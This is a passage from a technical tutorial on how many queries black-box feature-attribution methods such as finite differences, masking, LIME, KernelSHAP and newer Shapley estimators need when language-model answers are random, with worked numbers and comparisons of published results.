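$$h = \frac{\epsilon}{\beta}, \qquad N = \frac{16\,s^2\beta^2}{\epsilon^4}.$$

Halving the tolerance takes four times as many calls for the averaging alone. It also requires a smaller step, which magnifies the noise, so in total central differences take 8 times as many calls and forward differences take 16 times as many.

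With these counts, the estimate still falls outside the tolerance about 16 percent of the time if the curvature error is at its limit and the noise follows a bell curve. Allowing the noise only a quarter of the tolerance cuts this to about 2 percent but requires four times as many calls.

This example uses the toy lender again, at an income of 0.2, with $\beta = 6$ and $M = 12$. In this example, a language model makes the decision, and the API reports the probability of approval, $p$, with a standard deviation of 0.005, which is within the range measured above. The lower half of the table covers the case where the API returns only a word, "approve" with probability $p$ and "refuse" otherwise. Such a yes/no answer has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is at most 0.5.

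| What the API returns | Tolerance for the slope | Central difference | Forward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probability, $s = 0.005$ | 0.02 | 50 calls | 90,000 calls |
| A probability, $s = 0.005$ | 0.01 | 400 | 1.44 million |
| A word, $s = 0.5$ | 0.02 | 500,000 | 900 million |
| A word, $s = 0.5$ | 0.01 | 4 million | 14.4 billion |

At the tighter tolerance, the central difference can use a step of 0.05 and the forward difference only 0.0017, which explains most of the gap between them. Replacing the probability with a word multiplies every count by 10,000, because $s$ is 100 times larger and the counts grow with its square. The table's value of $s$ for probabilities may be too low. If a probability near one half varies over a range of 5 percentage points across 50 runs, as in the worst cases that Fu and colleagues found, its standard deviation is about 0.011, and the counts in the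 upper half of the table rise almost fivefold.

These counts are for one input. With $d$ inputs, the forward method can share its calls at $x$, which lowers the number of queries per input from $16s^2\beta^2/\epsilon^4$ toward a quarter of that when $d$ is large. Central differences have no calls to share across inputs. If the whole list of slopes must be within $\epsilon$ in straight-line distance, each slope has to be within $\epsilon/\sqrt d$, and the total number of queries for central differences grows with $d^{2.5}$, compared with $2d$ queries without noise.

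### Removing a whole piece

Masking a piece avoids the shrinking step because the target is the difference between the outputs with and without the piece, which is not divided by a small $h$. Halving the tolerance therefore requires only four times as many calls.

For a yes/no answer with a probability near one half, $n$ calls on each side give the difference a standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate) of

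$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25}{n}},$$

which is 0.05 when $n = 200$. An input with 100 pieces needs 100 masked prompts and one original, so a prober who sends each of them 200 times makes 20,200 calls.

She can reduce the total number of calls by sending the original more often than each masked prompt, since its average enters all 100 differences. The best ratio is $\sqrt d$ to 1. With 1,100 calls on the original and 110 on each masked prompt, every difference has the same standard error of 0.05, and the total falls to 12,100. Any error in the original's average still shifts all 100 differences by the same amount, which changes their sizes but not the ranking of the pieces.

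Large effects can be measured with far fewer calls. In the invented restaurant example from the first section, removing "not" lowered the probability of a positive verdict from 0.70 to 0.05. Ten calls per prompt would give an estimate of that difference with a standard error of 0.16, about a quarter of the effect.

An API that returns the probability reduces the number of calls needed much more than optimizing how they are allocated. With $s = 0.005$, one call per prompt gives each difference a standard error of 0.007, for 101 calls in total. Matching that precision with yes/no answers would take 10,000 calls per prompt, or about a million altogether.

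### Turning a text into a number

The calculations so far require a number from each call. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* used multiple-choice questions because one-letter answers are easy to compare. A prober can also ask for one-letter or yes/no answers without making more calls, but this changes the prompt. The model may rely on different parts of a contract when it has to reply "yes" or "no" than when it writes a page of advice.

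For free text, one option is the probability of the original answer. The prober records the answer $y$ to the full prompt and then measures how probable the same text is after she masks a piece. That probability is a product over tokens,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x),$$

and a model that can score a supplied text returns it in one call per mask. Logprobs for newly generated text are not enough, since the model may write something else. Counting how often the same text comes back is hopeless for long answers. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the exact text appears about once in 38,000 calls.

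This score also penalizes harmless changes of wording. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which have the same medical meaning but different probabilities.

Embedding distance handles such paraphrases better. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, placing texts of similar meaning close together, and the prober measures the distance between two lists. Every text gets a usable number, but each requires one call to the embedding model, a separate system. The distance also reflects length, tone and topic, so two answers that differ only in the word "not" may be closer together than two that give the same advice in different styles.

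A judge model, a second language model that reads and rates each answer, can check for the property of interest, such as whether the text recommends surgery. It adds one call per answer and makes mistakes. If it wrongly reports the property in a share $a$ of the texts that lack it, and misses it in a share $b$ of the texts that have it, the measured difference between two prompts is $1 - a - b$ times the true one. With both error rates at 10 percent, a 20-point difference appears as 16 points. Detecting it as reliably as with an error-free judge takes about 1.56 times as many calls, or roughly 313 where 200 were enough, plus the same number of calls to the judge. The extra calls do not correct the measured difference, which stays too small. If the judge errs more often on the answers to masked prompts, perhaps because they are shorter, it can also produce a difference where there is none.

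Training a scorer in advance moves the queries to the data-collection stage. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, collect prompts and answers from the target model and train a network to rate how well their sentences fit together. A second network then learns to pick out the prompt sentences that matter for a chosen answer sentence, and after training it needs no further calls to the target model. The result describes patterns in observed text. Rezaee and colleagues call it observational, not causal, so it doesn't replace removing a sentence and looking at the new answer.

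### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Rauba and colleagues built their method, distribution-based sensitivity analysis (DBSA), for APIs that return only random text. It compares the spread of answers to one prompt with the spread of answers to another, rather than comparing single answers. The procedure for each word is as follows.

1. GPT-4 proposes a few synonyms, and the program puts each one in place of the original word.
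2. The model answers the original and the changed prompt repeatedly at a temperature of 1. The default in the code is 40 answers to each.
3. An embedding model turns all the answers into lists of numbers.
4. The program computes the energy distance, $2A - B - C$, where $A$ is the average distance between answers to different prompts, and $B$ and $C$ are the average distances among answers to the same prompt.
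5. It pools the 80 answers, deals them at random into two groups of 40, and recomputes the distance, 500 times over. The p-value is the share of these shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one.

For example, if $A = 0.30$, $B = 0.20$ and $C = 0.22$, the energy distance is 0.18. If the synonym has no effect, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero.

One of the paper's test prompts, about an executive accused of insider trading, has 36 words and punctuation marks, and the published examples list three substitutes for each. Getting 40 answers to each of the 108 changed prompts and to the original takes 4,360 calls. The algorithm as printed draws fresh answers to the original for every comparison, which would raise the total to 8,640.

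In a legal example, words such as "agreement" and "California" had a large effect on the answers, while "product" and "governed" had little. In a clinical example, none of the five highest-ranked words passed the usual 5 percent threshold, and Rauba and colleagues took this as confirmation that the model was stable. Forty answers per prompt can't support that conclusion on their own. For yes/no answers split near 50 percent, the difference between two prompts would have a standard error of 0.11, so the test would often miss a real change of 20 points. Embeddings of whole texts may carry more information than a yes or no, but the paper has no known correct answers to check this against.

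DBSA also averages the p-values of a word's substitutes. If one synonym changes the answers drastically and two do nothing, their p-values might be 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The average is 0.33, so the word appears to have no significant effect. For three independent substitutes with no effect, the average falls below 0.05 only about 0.06 percent of the time, so the test is far stricter than its nominal 5 percent level.

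Seven models ranked the words of the clinical prompt quite differently. Rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, where 1 means the same order, and the correlation was only 0.14 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Rauba and colleagues attribute this to differences between the models, but noise in the rankings also lowers such correlations. They found, though, that the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stabilized as the number of answers grew. Repeating the ranking with the same model would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

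### Testing many pieces at once

Testing each of the 108 substitutes separately keeps two weak effects from hiding a strong one, but it also produces false positives. With a 5 percent threshold, about five of the 108 tests will come out positive even if no substitute has any effect. With 100 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 99.4 percent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 100 pieces, this lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0005, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent whether or not the tests are independent. With yes/no answers near 50 percent, 200 calls per prompt detect a 14-point change about 80 percent of the time at the uncorrected threshold. Detecting the same change equally often at the corrected threshold takes about 480 calls per prompt, which raises the total for 100 pieces from 20,200 calls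 to roughly 48,000.

Shuffling tests also need more shuffles. The usual formula counts the real arrangement as one of the shuffles, so 500 shuffles cannot produce a p-value below 1/501, or about 0.002, and no piece could pass a threshold of 0.0005. Passing that threshold requires at least 1,999 shuffles, which take computing time but no queries.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged pieces. The prober sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank $i$ whose p-value is at most $0.05\,i/100$, and flags every piece up to that rank. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0008, 0.0014 and 0.0030. Bonferroni flags only the first. Benjamini–Hochberg compares them with 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015 and 0.0020 and, if no later rank passes, flags the first three. Its guarantee covers independent tests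 and some kinds of positive dependence. Tests that share the same answers to the original prompt are not independent, so a prober who needs a firm guarantee can get one by using Bonferroni or by drawing fresh answers to the original prompt for each test.

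## How many queries do LIME and Shapley explanations need?

Removing one piece at a time uses each answer for a single score. A prober gets more from every call by removing a random half of the pieces each time. Of $N$ such queries, about half keep any given piece and half lack it, and the difference between the two average outputs has a variance of

$$\frac{s^2}{N/2} + \frac{s^2}{N/2} = \frac{4s^2}{N},$$

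where $s^2$ is the variance of a single output. All pieces share the same $N$ answers. Linear regression computes all the differences together and removes the part of the variance that comes from the other pieces. With yes/no answers, $s^2$ is at most 0.25, so 400 queries bring the standard error down to 0.05, and the regression needs roughly one extra query for each score it estimates. For 100 pieces that makes about 500 calls. Removing the pieces one at a time took 12,100 for the same standard error.

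However, removing one piece measures its effect on an otherwise intact input, while the regression measures its average effect when about half of the other pieces are missing. LIME and Shapley values give different weights to each degree of masking, and the number of queries they need depends heavily on those weights.

### LIME and the problem of tiny weights

LIME computes its scores in four steps.

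1. It divides the input into $d$ pieces and draws $n$ masks, keeping each piece with probability one half.
2. It queries the model on each masked input.
3. It gives each mask $z$ a weight, $\pi(z) = e^{-r/\sigma^2}$, where $r$ is the number of removed pieces and $\sigma$ is a setting called the kernel width.
4. It fits a linear model by choosing the list of scores $v$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \pi(z_t)\,\bigl(f(x^{(t)}) - v\cdot z_t\bigr)^2 + \lambda\|v\|^2.$$

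The last term is a regularization penalty, with default strength $\lambda = 1$, that pulls all the scores toward zero. Normally it keeps a few odd answers from producing extreme scores, but Tan, Tian and Li (2023) show in *GLIME* that it can completely outweigh the answers. They use a width of 0.25, LIME's default for images. With 20 pieces, a mask that removes ten then has a weight of $e^{-160}$, or about $10^{-70}$, and even a mask that removes one has a weight of only about $10^{-7}$. Only about 2 in 100,000 random masks keep 19 or more pieces, so most runs of 16,384 masks contain none.

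The weighted errors then sum to almost zero, and the penalty shrinks the scores toward zero. Which piece ranks first depends on the few masks that happened to remove the least. Tan and colleagues ran LIME on an example image with two random seeds and 16,384 masks each. The two explanations had a Jaccard index (the number of pieces two lists share, divided by the number that appear in either) below 0.4. Two lists of 20 pieces with an index of 0.4 share about 11.

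The severity of the problem depends on how the software measures distance. The default image weights from Garreau and Mardaoui have the same width of 0.25, but their distance depends on the angle between two masks instead of the number of removed pieces, so a half-masked picture still gets a weight of about one half. A larger width has a similar effect. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* sets it to $0.75\sqrt d$, which in the formula above gives a half-masked input a weight of 0.41. A prober who finds LIME unstable should therefore check the weights before running more queries.

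### Drawing the masks close to the input

GLIME, the method that Tan and colleagues propose, builds the weights into the sampling. Its binomial version keeps each piece with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

and then counts every answer fully. In the long run it gives the same scores as LIME, provided the penalty is rescaled to match. At a width of 1, it keeps each piece with probability 0.73, so an input with 20 pieces loses five or six on average. LIME at the same width removes ten on average and then gives the answer a weight of about 0.00005. Nearly all of its queries go to inputs that hardly count.

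Tan and colleagues prove how many queries are enough to bring the scores within $\epsilon$ of their long-run values with probability $1-\delta$. Leaving out constant factors, the numbers are

$$\frac{d^9\, 2^{8d}\, e^{8/\sigma^2}}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{4d}{\delta} \ \text{ for LIME} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{d^5\, e^{4/\sigma^2}}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{4d}{\delta} \ \text{ for GLIME.}$$

The GLIME paper concludes that GLIME converges exponentially faster than LIME. But both query counts are upper bounds, so the gap between them doesn't prove that LIME needs exponentially more queries. With 20 pieces, the factor $2^{8d}$ alone makes LIME's bound about $10^{48}$, although only 1,048,576 different masks exist and a prober could try them all. GLIME's bound is also far too high to plan with at the default width, where $e^{4/\sigma^2}$ is about $6 \times 10^{27}$.

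The experiments covered 100 ImageNet pictures and ten random seeds. At the default width, LIME's top-20 lists had an average Jaccard index of about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 masks, while GLIME gave stable lists with 200 to 400. This result is weak evidence for the binomial version of GLIME, because at a width of 0.25 its formula removes each piece only about once in nine million draws. All 400 masks of a 20-piece picture would almost certainly leave it intact, so runs with different seeds would send identical queries and agree whatever the model does. A second version, which adds Gaussian noise to the input instead of removing pieces, avoids this problem and was also stable.

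Results at larger widths are mixed. *Informative Perturbation Selection* compared the stability of top-5 lists after 500 queries, using a width of $0.75\sqrt d$. GLIME was more stable than LIME on ImageNet, with a Jaccard index of 0.92 against 0.70, but less stable on handwritten digits (0.52 against 0.73) and on all four tabular data sets. Sampling close to the input saves queries when LIME's weights are extreme, but may not when they are moderate.

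### A bound for numerical inputs

For inputs made of numbers, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, analyze a simpler procedure called continuous LIME. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input number and fits an ordinary linear regression, without weights or penalty. Its long-run result is the same as that of SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients. If the model's outputs lie between −1 and 1, the explanation is within $\epsilon$ of this long-run result, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after

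$$n \ge C\,\frac{d\,\ln(d/\delta)}{\min\bigl(\epsilon\sigma^2,\ \epsilon\sigma^3/\|x\|,\ \|x\|,\ 1/\sigma^2\bigr)^2}$$

queries, where $C$ is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. Take 100 inputs, $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$, and both $\sigma$ and $\|x\|$ equal to 1. The bound is then about $76{,}000\,C$. Halving the tolerance multiplies it by 4, and halving $\sigma$ multiplies it by 64.

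In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues needed far fewer queries than this, and less noise made the method converge faster, contrary to the bound. This is probably because the theorem covers every function with outputs in that range, including jagged ones. A smooth model is almost linear within a small cloud of points, and a regression on a linear function needs only $d + 1$ exact outputs. If the outputs themselves are random, a small cloud magnifies their errors, as a small step does for finite differences.

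### Estimating the number of queries along the way

Instead of relying on a worst-case bound, a prober can make a small first batch of queries and use it to predict how many more she needs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, do this with BayesLIME, a version of LIME that reports an interval around each score. After $S$ initial queries, the estimated number of additional queries is

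$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/q)^2} - S.$$

Here $s^2$ is the average weighted squared error of the linear fit, $\bar\pi$ is the average weight, and $q$ is 1.96 for 95 percent intervals. The 4 comes from the same source as the 4 in $4s^2/N$ above. Slack and colleagues call $W$ the width of the interval, but in the formula it is the distance from the score to either end, so a prober who wants a total width of 0.1 enters 0.05. With $S = 200$, $s^2 = 0.04$ and $\bar\pi = 0.5$, she needs 292 more queries for a total width of 0.1, or 1,767 more for a total width of 0.05.

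The formula does not contain $d$, because it sets the precision of each score separately. But $s^2$ differs greatly between inputs. For pictures of the digit 4, the estimated number of queries ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest precision tested and from 200 to 20,000 at tighter ones. Using the same number of queries for every input would therefore waste queries on some and leave the scores for others imprecise. The 95 percent intervals based on 100 queries were fairly reliable, containing the score from a 10,000-query run in 91 to 97 percent of cases. They cover only the sampling error of the linear fit, not how far that fit departs from the model.

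BayesLIME can also choose its queries by drawing a batch of candidate masks and favoring those for which the linear model's prediction is most uncertain. On pictures of French bulldogs, the quality of the fit leveled off within a couple of hundred queries, compared with more than 1,000 for random masks.

EAGLE, the procedure from *Informative Perturbation Selection*, multiplies that uncertainty by the mask's weight, so it doesn't spend queries on distant inputs that hardly count. The paper proves that the whole list of scores is within $\epsilon$ of the true list $\phi$, in straight-line distance and with probability at least $1-\delta$, after

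$$T \ge \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{(b + \|\phi\|)^2}{\epsilon^2} - 1\right), \qquad b = s\sqrt{d + 2\sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)} + 2\ln(1/\delta)}$$

queries. In this formula $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\kappa$ measures how much each query contributes, on average, to the combination of scores that the masks determine worst. For a fixed $\kappa$, the count grows linearly with $d$, logarithmically with $1/\delta$ and with the square of $1/\epsilon$.

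For random half masks with equal weights, $\kappa$ is about one quarter. With 100 pieces, $s = 0.2$, $\|\phi\| = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 4,500 queries. Reducing the failure probability tenfold raises the bound only to 4,900, while halving the tolerance raises it to 18,200. The bound grows linearly in $d$ because it applies to the error of the whole list of scores. If every score has the same variance, the squared error of the list is $d$ times that of a single score.

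The theorem assumes that the model is linear in the pieces, apart from Gaussian noise, and takes $\kappa$ as given. Elsewhere, the paper limits each perturbation to length 1. Under that limit $\kappa$ cannot exceed $1/d$, which would make the query count quadratic in $d$. The theorem holds without the limit, so the count stays linear in $d$ for ordinary masks of zeros and ones.

In tests on six data sets, EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to reduce its uncertainty as much as BayesLIME did with 500. The comparison uses each method's own estimate of its uncertainty, which EAGLE is built to reduce, and doesn't measure how close the explanations are to a known correct one.

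### What Shapley values measure

LIME's scores change with the kernel width. Shapley values have no such setting, although they still depend on the baseline that replaces missing pieces. Write $f(S)$ for the output when the prober keeps the pieces in the set $S$ and masks the rest. The Shapley value of piece $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \text{ without } i} \frac{1}{d\binom{d-1}{|S|}}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr],$$

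where $|S|$ is the number of pieces in $S$. The bracket is the change in output when piece $i$ joins the others. The factor in front gives every set size the same total weight. Equivalently, one can add the pieces in every possible order and average the change that piece $i$ makes when its turn comes.

Suppose that piece 1 adds 0.6 to the output by itself, while pieces 2 and 3 add 0.3 only when both are present. The eight masks give these outputs:

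| Pieces kept | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Piece 1 always adds 0.6, so its value is 0.6. Piece 2 adds nothing to the empty set or to piece 1, but it adds 0.3 to piece 3 or to pieces 1 and 3 together. The weights of these four cases are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the value of piece 2 is $0.3/6 + 0.3/3 = 0.15$. By symmetry, piece 3 also gets 0.15. The three values add up to 0.9, the difference between the model's outputs on the full and the empty input. Removing each piece alone from the full input would give 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2 because the joint effect of pieces 2 and 3 is counted twice.

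Calculating Shapley values exactly for an input with $d$ pieces requires the model's output for all $2^d$ masks, which is about a million for 20 pieces, a billion for 30 and $10^{30}$ for 100. The simplest estimate, permutation sampling, averages over a few random orders of the pieces instead of all of them. Each order takes $d - 1$ new queries besides the full and empty inputs, but each output helps to estimate at most two of the $d$ values.

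### KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP

KernelSHAP gets more from each answer by treating the problem as a regression. The Shapley values are the list $\phi$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{0<|S|<d} \frac{1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}\Bigl(f(S) - f(\emptyset) - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2$$

subject to the condition that they add up to the difference between the full and the empty input. Using all masks gives the exact values. KernelSHAP draws a sample of masks and solves the same regression on those, so every answer affects all the scores.

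In the example with three pieces, the best fit is (0.6, 0.15, 0.15), as expected, and the regression objective is 0.015. The objective is above zero because the fit is off by 0.15 on four of the six outputs in the sum.

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, changed how KernelSHAP draws its masks. A mask's leverage score measures how much the model's output on that mask can influence the regression, and they proved that a mask of size $|S|$ has score $1/\binom{d}{|S|}$. Their method, Leverage SHAP, samples masks in proportion to these scores by picking a size from 1 to $d-1$ uniformly at random and then a random mask of that size. KernelSHAP favors very small and very large masks more strongly.

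With probability $1-\delta$, Leverage SHAP brings the objective to within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of its minimum, using on the order of

$$d\log\frac{d}{\delta} + \frac{d}{\epsilon\delta}$$

queries. For a fixed accuracy, this is only slightly more than proportional to $d$. Musco and Witter note that Tyler Chen and colleagues later proved guarantees for KernelSHAP as well.

A small objective doesn't guarantee accurate Shapley values. Musco and Witter show that the squared error of the list of values, relative to the list's squared length, is at most $\epsilon\gamma$. Here $\gamma$ compares what the best linear fit misses with what it captures of the differences between pieces. If the model is additive, $\gamma$ is zero and the values are exact. In the three-piece example, $\gamma$ is one third. If a model responds mainly to combinations of pieces, $\gamma$ can be so large that the bound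 is too loose to be useful, and the prober doesn't know $\gamma$ beforehand. The bound also applies to the list as a whole, so a small value may still have the wrong sign.

Suppose 100 pieces have $\gamma = 1/3$ and the prober wants a relative error of 10 percent with a failure probability of 10 percent. She needs $\epsilon = 0.03$, and the formula gives about 34,000 queries if its unspecified constants equal 1. Far fewer may be enough in practice. Musco and Witter tested Leverage SHAP and KernelSHAP on a data set with 101 attributes of US communities, using about ten queries per attribute. Leverage SHAP had an average squared relative error of 0.014, which corresponds to a relative error of about 12 percent. The average squared relative error was 0.023 for the optimized KernelSHAP from the standard software library and 0.118 for the basic version.

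Random answers add to these counts. If each answer has noise with variance $s^2$, the regression identity implies that $m$ masks drawn by leverage scores give each Shapley value a noise variance of about

$$\frac{2s^2}{m}\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac{1}{d-1}\right).$$

For 100 pieces this is about $10s^2/m$, compared with $4s^2/N$ for random half masks. With yes/no answers, a standard error of 0.05 therefore takes a little over 1,000 calls, not counting error from interactions.

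### Why masks work better in pairs

Most current estimators pair each mask with its opposite, which keeps exactly the pieces the first removes. In Musco and Witter's experiments on sample size, pairing cut the squared error by a factor of about four or more in every setting, and two papers from 2026 explain why.

Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, extend KernelSHAP by fitting a polynomial with extra terms for pieces that act together. They get Shapley values by dividing the coefficient of each joint term equally among its pieces. The fit needs more queries than terms, and for 100 pieces a second-order polynomial has 5,050 terms and a third-order one has 166,750. But they prove that, given enough masks to determine both fits, KernelSHAP with paired masks gives exactly the same Shapley values as the second-order polynomial fitted to the same pairs, so the prober gets the benefit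 of all the pairwise terms without fitting them.

The reason is a cancellation. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, split the output into an even part, which is the same for a mask and its opposite, and an odd part, which changes sign between them. The odd part is

$$f_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{f(S) - f(S^c)}{2},$$

where $S^c$ contains the pieces that $S$ lacks. In the even part, any change that piece $i$ makes when it joins a set comes with an equal and opposite change when it joins the remaining pieces. Both changes have the same weight in the Shapley formula, so the even part contributes nothing. Pairing makes the regression fit the two parts separately, and errors in the even part no longer disturb the scores. Fumagalli and colleagues also prove the general pattern that *PolySHAP* had conjectured: with paired masks, every fit of odd order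 gives the same Shapley values as the fit of the next higher order.

If a model has no interactions among three or more pieces, about $2d$ exact outputs are enough to compute all the Shapley values. Each piece's Shapley value is then the average of how much the output rises when the piece is added to the empty input and how much it falls when the piece is removed from the full input. In the example, adding piece 2 to the empty input changes nothing, and removing it from the full input lowers the output by 0.3, so its Shapley value is 0.15. For 100 pieces, this takes about 200 queries instead of $10^{30}$.

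The shortcut fails with larger interactions. If three pieces add 0.3 only when all of them are present, each piece's Shapley value is 0.1, but the average of the two effects is 0.15. The prober can detect this kind of failure because the scores add up to 0.45 instead of 0.3, but she would miss errors that cancel in the sum.

### The estimators of 2026 at equal budgets

To capture interactions among three or more pieces, OddSHAP, the method from *An Odd Estimator*, first fits a set of decision trees to the paired answers. It uses the trees to help find the odd-order interactions that seem to matter most, then runs a regression on those interactions and the single pieces. By default, the regression has one term for every ten queries. With fewer than ten queries per piece, OddSHAP returns the Shapley values of the trees instead.

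Fumagalli and colleagues compared it with other estimators at about 100 masks per piece. One of them, RegressionMSR, also fits decision trees and then corrects for the errors they leave. The table includes the third-order version of PolySHAP, which was too large for the data sets with the most pieces. It gives the root-mean-square error per score in the units of each model's output, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

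| Input and number of pieces | Masks | Permutation sampling | Leverage SHAP | PolySHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review, 14 | 1,440 | 0.025 | 0.0088 | 0.0089 | 0.0056 | 0.0068 |
| Real estate, 15 | 1,722 | 0.073 | 0.018 | 0.0006 | 0.0036 | 0.0007 |
| Photograph, 16 | 1,705 | 0.011 | 0.0059 | 0.0062 | 0.0032 | 0.0036 |
| Cancer data, 30 | 2,281 | 0.010 | 0.0057 | 0.0063 | 0.017 | 0.0020 |
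| Health survey, 79 | 5,864 | 0.059 | 0.025 | – | 0.015 | 0.0076 |
| Crime data, 101 | 11,126 | 1.6 | 0.87 | – | 0.75 | 0.36 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank, but its advantage was largest on tabular data, where the models were themselves sets of decision trees. On the film reviews and photographs, where the models were neural networks, RegressionMSR was slightly better than OddSHAP, and plain Leverage SHAP had less than twice OddSHAP's error. The third-order PolySHAP was excellent on the real-estate data but no better than Leverage SHAP on the neural networks.

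Another competitor, a fixed design that assumes no interactions among five or more pieces, had an error of 0.0008 on the cancer data, lower than OddSHAP's. On the film reviews, its error was 0.040, about six times OddSHAP's. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that interactions among many pieces matter little in tree models but remain active in deep networks. This is a reason to distrust methods that ignore such interactions when probing a neural network.

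The number of queries per mask depends on the data. For the tabular data, the output for a mask is an average over 50 background records that fill in the missing values. If each record needs its own call to the model, the 11,126 masks in the last row take 556,300 calls. The film reviews and photographs use a fixed baseline, so each mask takes one call.

### Choosing masks from earlier answers

All the estimators in the table choose their masks without looking at the answers. Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026) point out in *ShaplEIG* that this is hard to improve on with a linear model, because the uncertainty of its scores depends only on which masks the prober has sent. EAGLE's selection rule also never uses the answers, so a prober could work out all the masks before the first call.

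ShaplEIG replaces the linear model with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that predicts the output for every mask and the uncertainty of each prediction. The method starts with $d + 1$ masks. It then repeatedly picks the mask that should reduce the uncertainty of the Shapley values most, queries it and refits the Gaussian process. Each refit uses the answers so far to estimate which pieces affect the output, so the method can concentrate its next queries on masks that differ in those pieces.

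The tests covered 15 problems with 8 to 101 pieces and budgets of up to 512 masks. At equal budgets, ShaplEIG had a lower mean squared error overall than KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP, permutation sampling and RegressionMSR. It was ahead at every budget on most problems, and on the rest a competitor overtook it only briefly. Much of the gain came from how it chose masks. The same Gaussian process did worse with random masks, and often worse still when it always queried the mask with the most uncertain output, because that output may barely affect the Shapley values.

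ShaplEIG's computations between queries can add up to hours or days. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) applies the odd-part result to the Gaussian process. It queries masks in pairs, models only half the difference between their outputs, and refits less often. It matched ShaplEIG's accuracy with up to 1,634 times less computing overhead, but it didn't reduce the number of queries.

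At equal total time, ShapleyOG had a lower average error than Leverage SHAP, RegressionMSR and OddSHAP once each evaluation took a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough. The result may differ for a prober who can send many calls at once. At a tenth of a second each, 5,000 evaluations take more than eight minutes in sequence, but a method with a fixed list of masks could finish them in five seconds by running 100 at a time.

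## Can fewer queries than inputs suffice, and how finely can an input be divided?

Forward differences and the regressions behind LIME and KernelSHAP estimate a separate number for each of the $d$ pieces, so they need about $d$ queries or more. A prober who knows that only $k$ pieces matter, with $k$ much smaller than $d$, can use far fewer. The earlier proof that a gradient takes at least $d + 1$ queries doesn't apply in this case, because it assumes the gradient can point in any direction.

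### Finding one piece by halving

Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 pieces affects the output and that answers are exact. The prober removes half of the pieces. If the output changes, the relevant piece is among those she removed, and otherwise it is among the rest. Each query halves the candidates, so after querying the original input she needs 10 more queries to find the piece, or $\log_2 d$ for $d$ pieces.

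She can also choose all the queries in advance. She numbers the pieces from 0 to 1,023 in binary, and query $t$ removes every piece whose number has a 1 as its $t$-th digit. If the output changes in query $t$, the $t$-th digit of the relevant piece's number is 1; otherwise it is 0.

If the inputs are numerical and only one has a nonzero slope, two queries besides the original are enough to identify it. *On the Power of Adaptivity in Sparse Recovery* (Indyk, Price and Woodruff, 2011) describes this method for linear measurements. The first query moves every input by $h$, and the second moves each input $i$ by $i \times h$. If input $j$ has the nonzero slope $g$ and the steps are small, the output changes by $hg$ in the first query and by $jhg$ in the second, so the ratio of the second change to the first is $j$. Masks can't do this, because they can only keep or remove a piece.

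*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2021) applies a similar search to pictures. Its method, h-Shap, cuts a picture into four quadrants and calculates their exact Shapley values from all 16 ways of masking them. It discards the quadrants with a value of zero, cuts the others into four again, and continues down to a chosen size. With $k$ relevant pieces among $d$, this takes at most $16k\log_4 d$ model calls. For a picture of about a million pixels with one relevant pixel, the maximum is 160 calls.

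The tests used networks that detect crosses in synthetic pictures, malaria parasites in blood smears, and green traffic lights in street scenes. h-Shap was 10 to 100 times faster than other Shapley-based methods, and its explanations matched the marked objects better. Its guarantee requires the model to output 1 whenever at least one relevant piece is visible, and 0 otherwise. The model no longer meets this requirement when the pieces are much smaller than the object. In the blood smears, a patch of 5 by 5 pixels showed too little of a cell for the network to recognize it, so the explanation failed, and no number of queries could have fixed it.

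### Several relevant pieces at once

Compressed sensing finds $k$ relevant pieces with queries the prober can fix in advance. She sends random masks, then looks for a list of mostly zero scores that fits all the answers.

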